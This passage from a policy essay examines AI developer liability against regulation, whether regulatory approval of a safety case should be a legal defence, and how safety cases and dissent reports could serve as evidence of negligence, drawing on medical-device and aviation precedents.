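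Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to review systems that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage matters little for catastrophes. A regulator that reviewed 20 safety cases a year at $5 million each would spend $100 million, which would be worthwhile if the reviews reduced the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

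Shavell concluded that governments often need both liability and regulation. For AI, liability is suited to harms that a developer can pay for and a victim can trace, such as an agent breaking into another company's network. Bessent's faith in liability seems reasonable for those cases. Liability is poorly suited to preventing a pandemic, because the developer could not pay for the harm and the victims might never prove that the pathogen's designer got help from its AI. A regulator would have to step in before the harm happened.

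### Whether approval should be a defence

If a country regulates AI developers and also lets people sue them for harm, its courts will eventually hear a case against a developer whose approved system hurt someone. The law could treat the approval in several ways.

| Effect of approval in court | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|
| It blocks most lawsuits about the product's safety | Medical devices that pass the fullest US review |
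| The court presumes the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise | An early version of California's SB 813, for certified AI models |
| It is evidence of care, but not conclusive | The usual American approach to a company that followed regulations |
| It makes no difference | Strict liability |

In the medical example, protection from lawsuits depends on how thorough the review was. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a heart catheter that had burst inside a patient, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device under a law that overrides conflicting state requirements. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection for a pacemaker that went through a quicker process, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device resembled an existing one.

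Developers can argue that a defence would be fair, since they would have disclosed their evidence and satisfied the regulator. It would also give them the legal certainty that safety cases otherwise lack. But nobody yet knows how many bad AI safety cases reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of them, a full defence would leave victims to bear the losses from the regulator's mistakes as well as the developer's.

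A full defence would also waste the developer's superior knowledge. Suppose a developer knows about a flaw that the regulator has missed. The flaw has a one in 50 chance of causing $2 billion of harm and would cost $15 million to fix. The expected harm is $40 million, so under strict liability the developer would fix the flaw, provided victims could trace the harm. With a full defence, it would save $15 million by saying nothing and leaving the flaw in place. Shavell argued that following regulations shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, because a company with that protection would have no motive to do more than the regulations required.

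A compromise would protect the developer only against claims about hazards it had fully disclosed. In the example, if the regulator responded to disclosure by demanding the $15 million fix, the developer would gain by disclosing the flaw only if there was more than a 37.5 per cent chance that a court would later discover the concealment and make it pay. Whistleblower protection and a duty to keep test records would raise that chance.

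The law would also have to define approval carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which a government evaluator would have to test each model but could not block it. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. If the law counted a missed deadline as approval, developers would gain legal protection whenever the evaluator was too overworked to finish on time. The institute regards liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, as the framework's backstop.

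Federal law could have a similar effect, though less obviously. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the override also covered ordinary negligence claims, which mostly arise under state law, victims would depend on whatever right to sue the federal bill gave them.

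### The safety case as evidence of negligence

A safety case can also help people suing the developer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use one to assess afterwards whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model. The safety case records which hazards the developer knew about, what it thought of them, and which safeguards it considered.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that there is a one in 1,000 chance per year that attackers will use its model to do $5 billion of damage, but rejects a monitoring system that costs $2 million a year and would halve the risk. By the developer's own estimate, the system would have prevented an average of $2.5 million of damage a year,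 so a victim's lawyer would have a strong argument that the developer was careless.

Without the safety case, the lawyer would have to reconstruct those numbers from emails and expert testimony. A developer that had never estimated the risk might be in a better position. In an experiment the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly when the companies had carefully weighed the costs and benefits before accepting a risk. Developers might respond by asking lawyers to remove the most informative parts of a safety case. The dissent reports in OpenAI's guidelines would be especially vulnerable to removal, because a good one is a signed explanation of why the company should have stopped.

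American aviation law addresses a similar problem by barring National Transportation Safety Board accident reports from lawsuits for damages. An AI law could protect dissent reports in the same way, while letting courts see the safety case and the test results. Employees might then write more frankly, but victims would lose some of their best evidence. Alternatively, the law could require developers to record their risk estimates and the safeguards they rejected, and let courts assume the worst about anything missing. That would remove the advantage of not asking about risks, though developers would still have a reason to make their estimates low.
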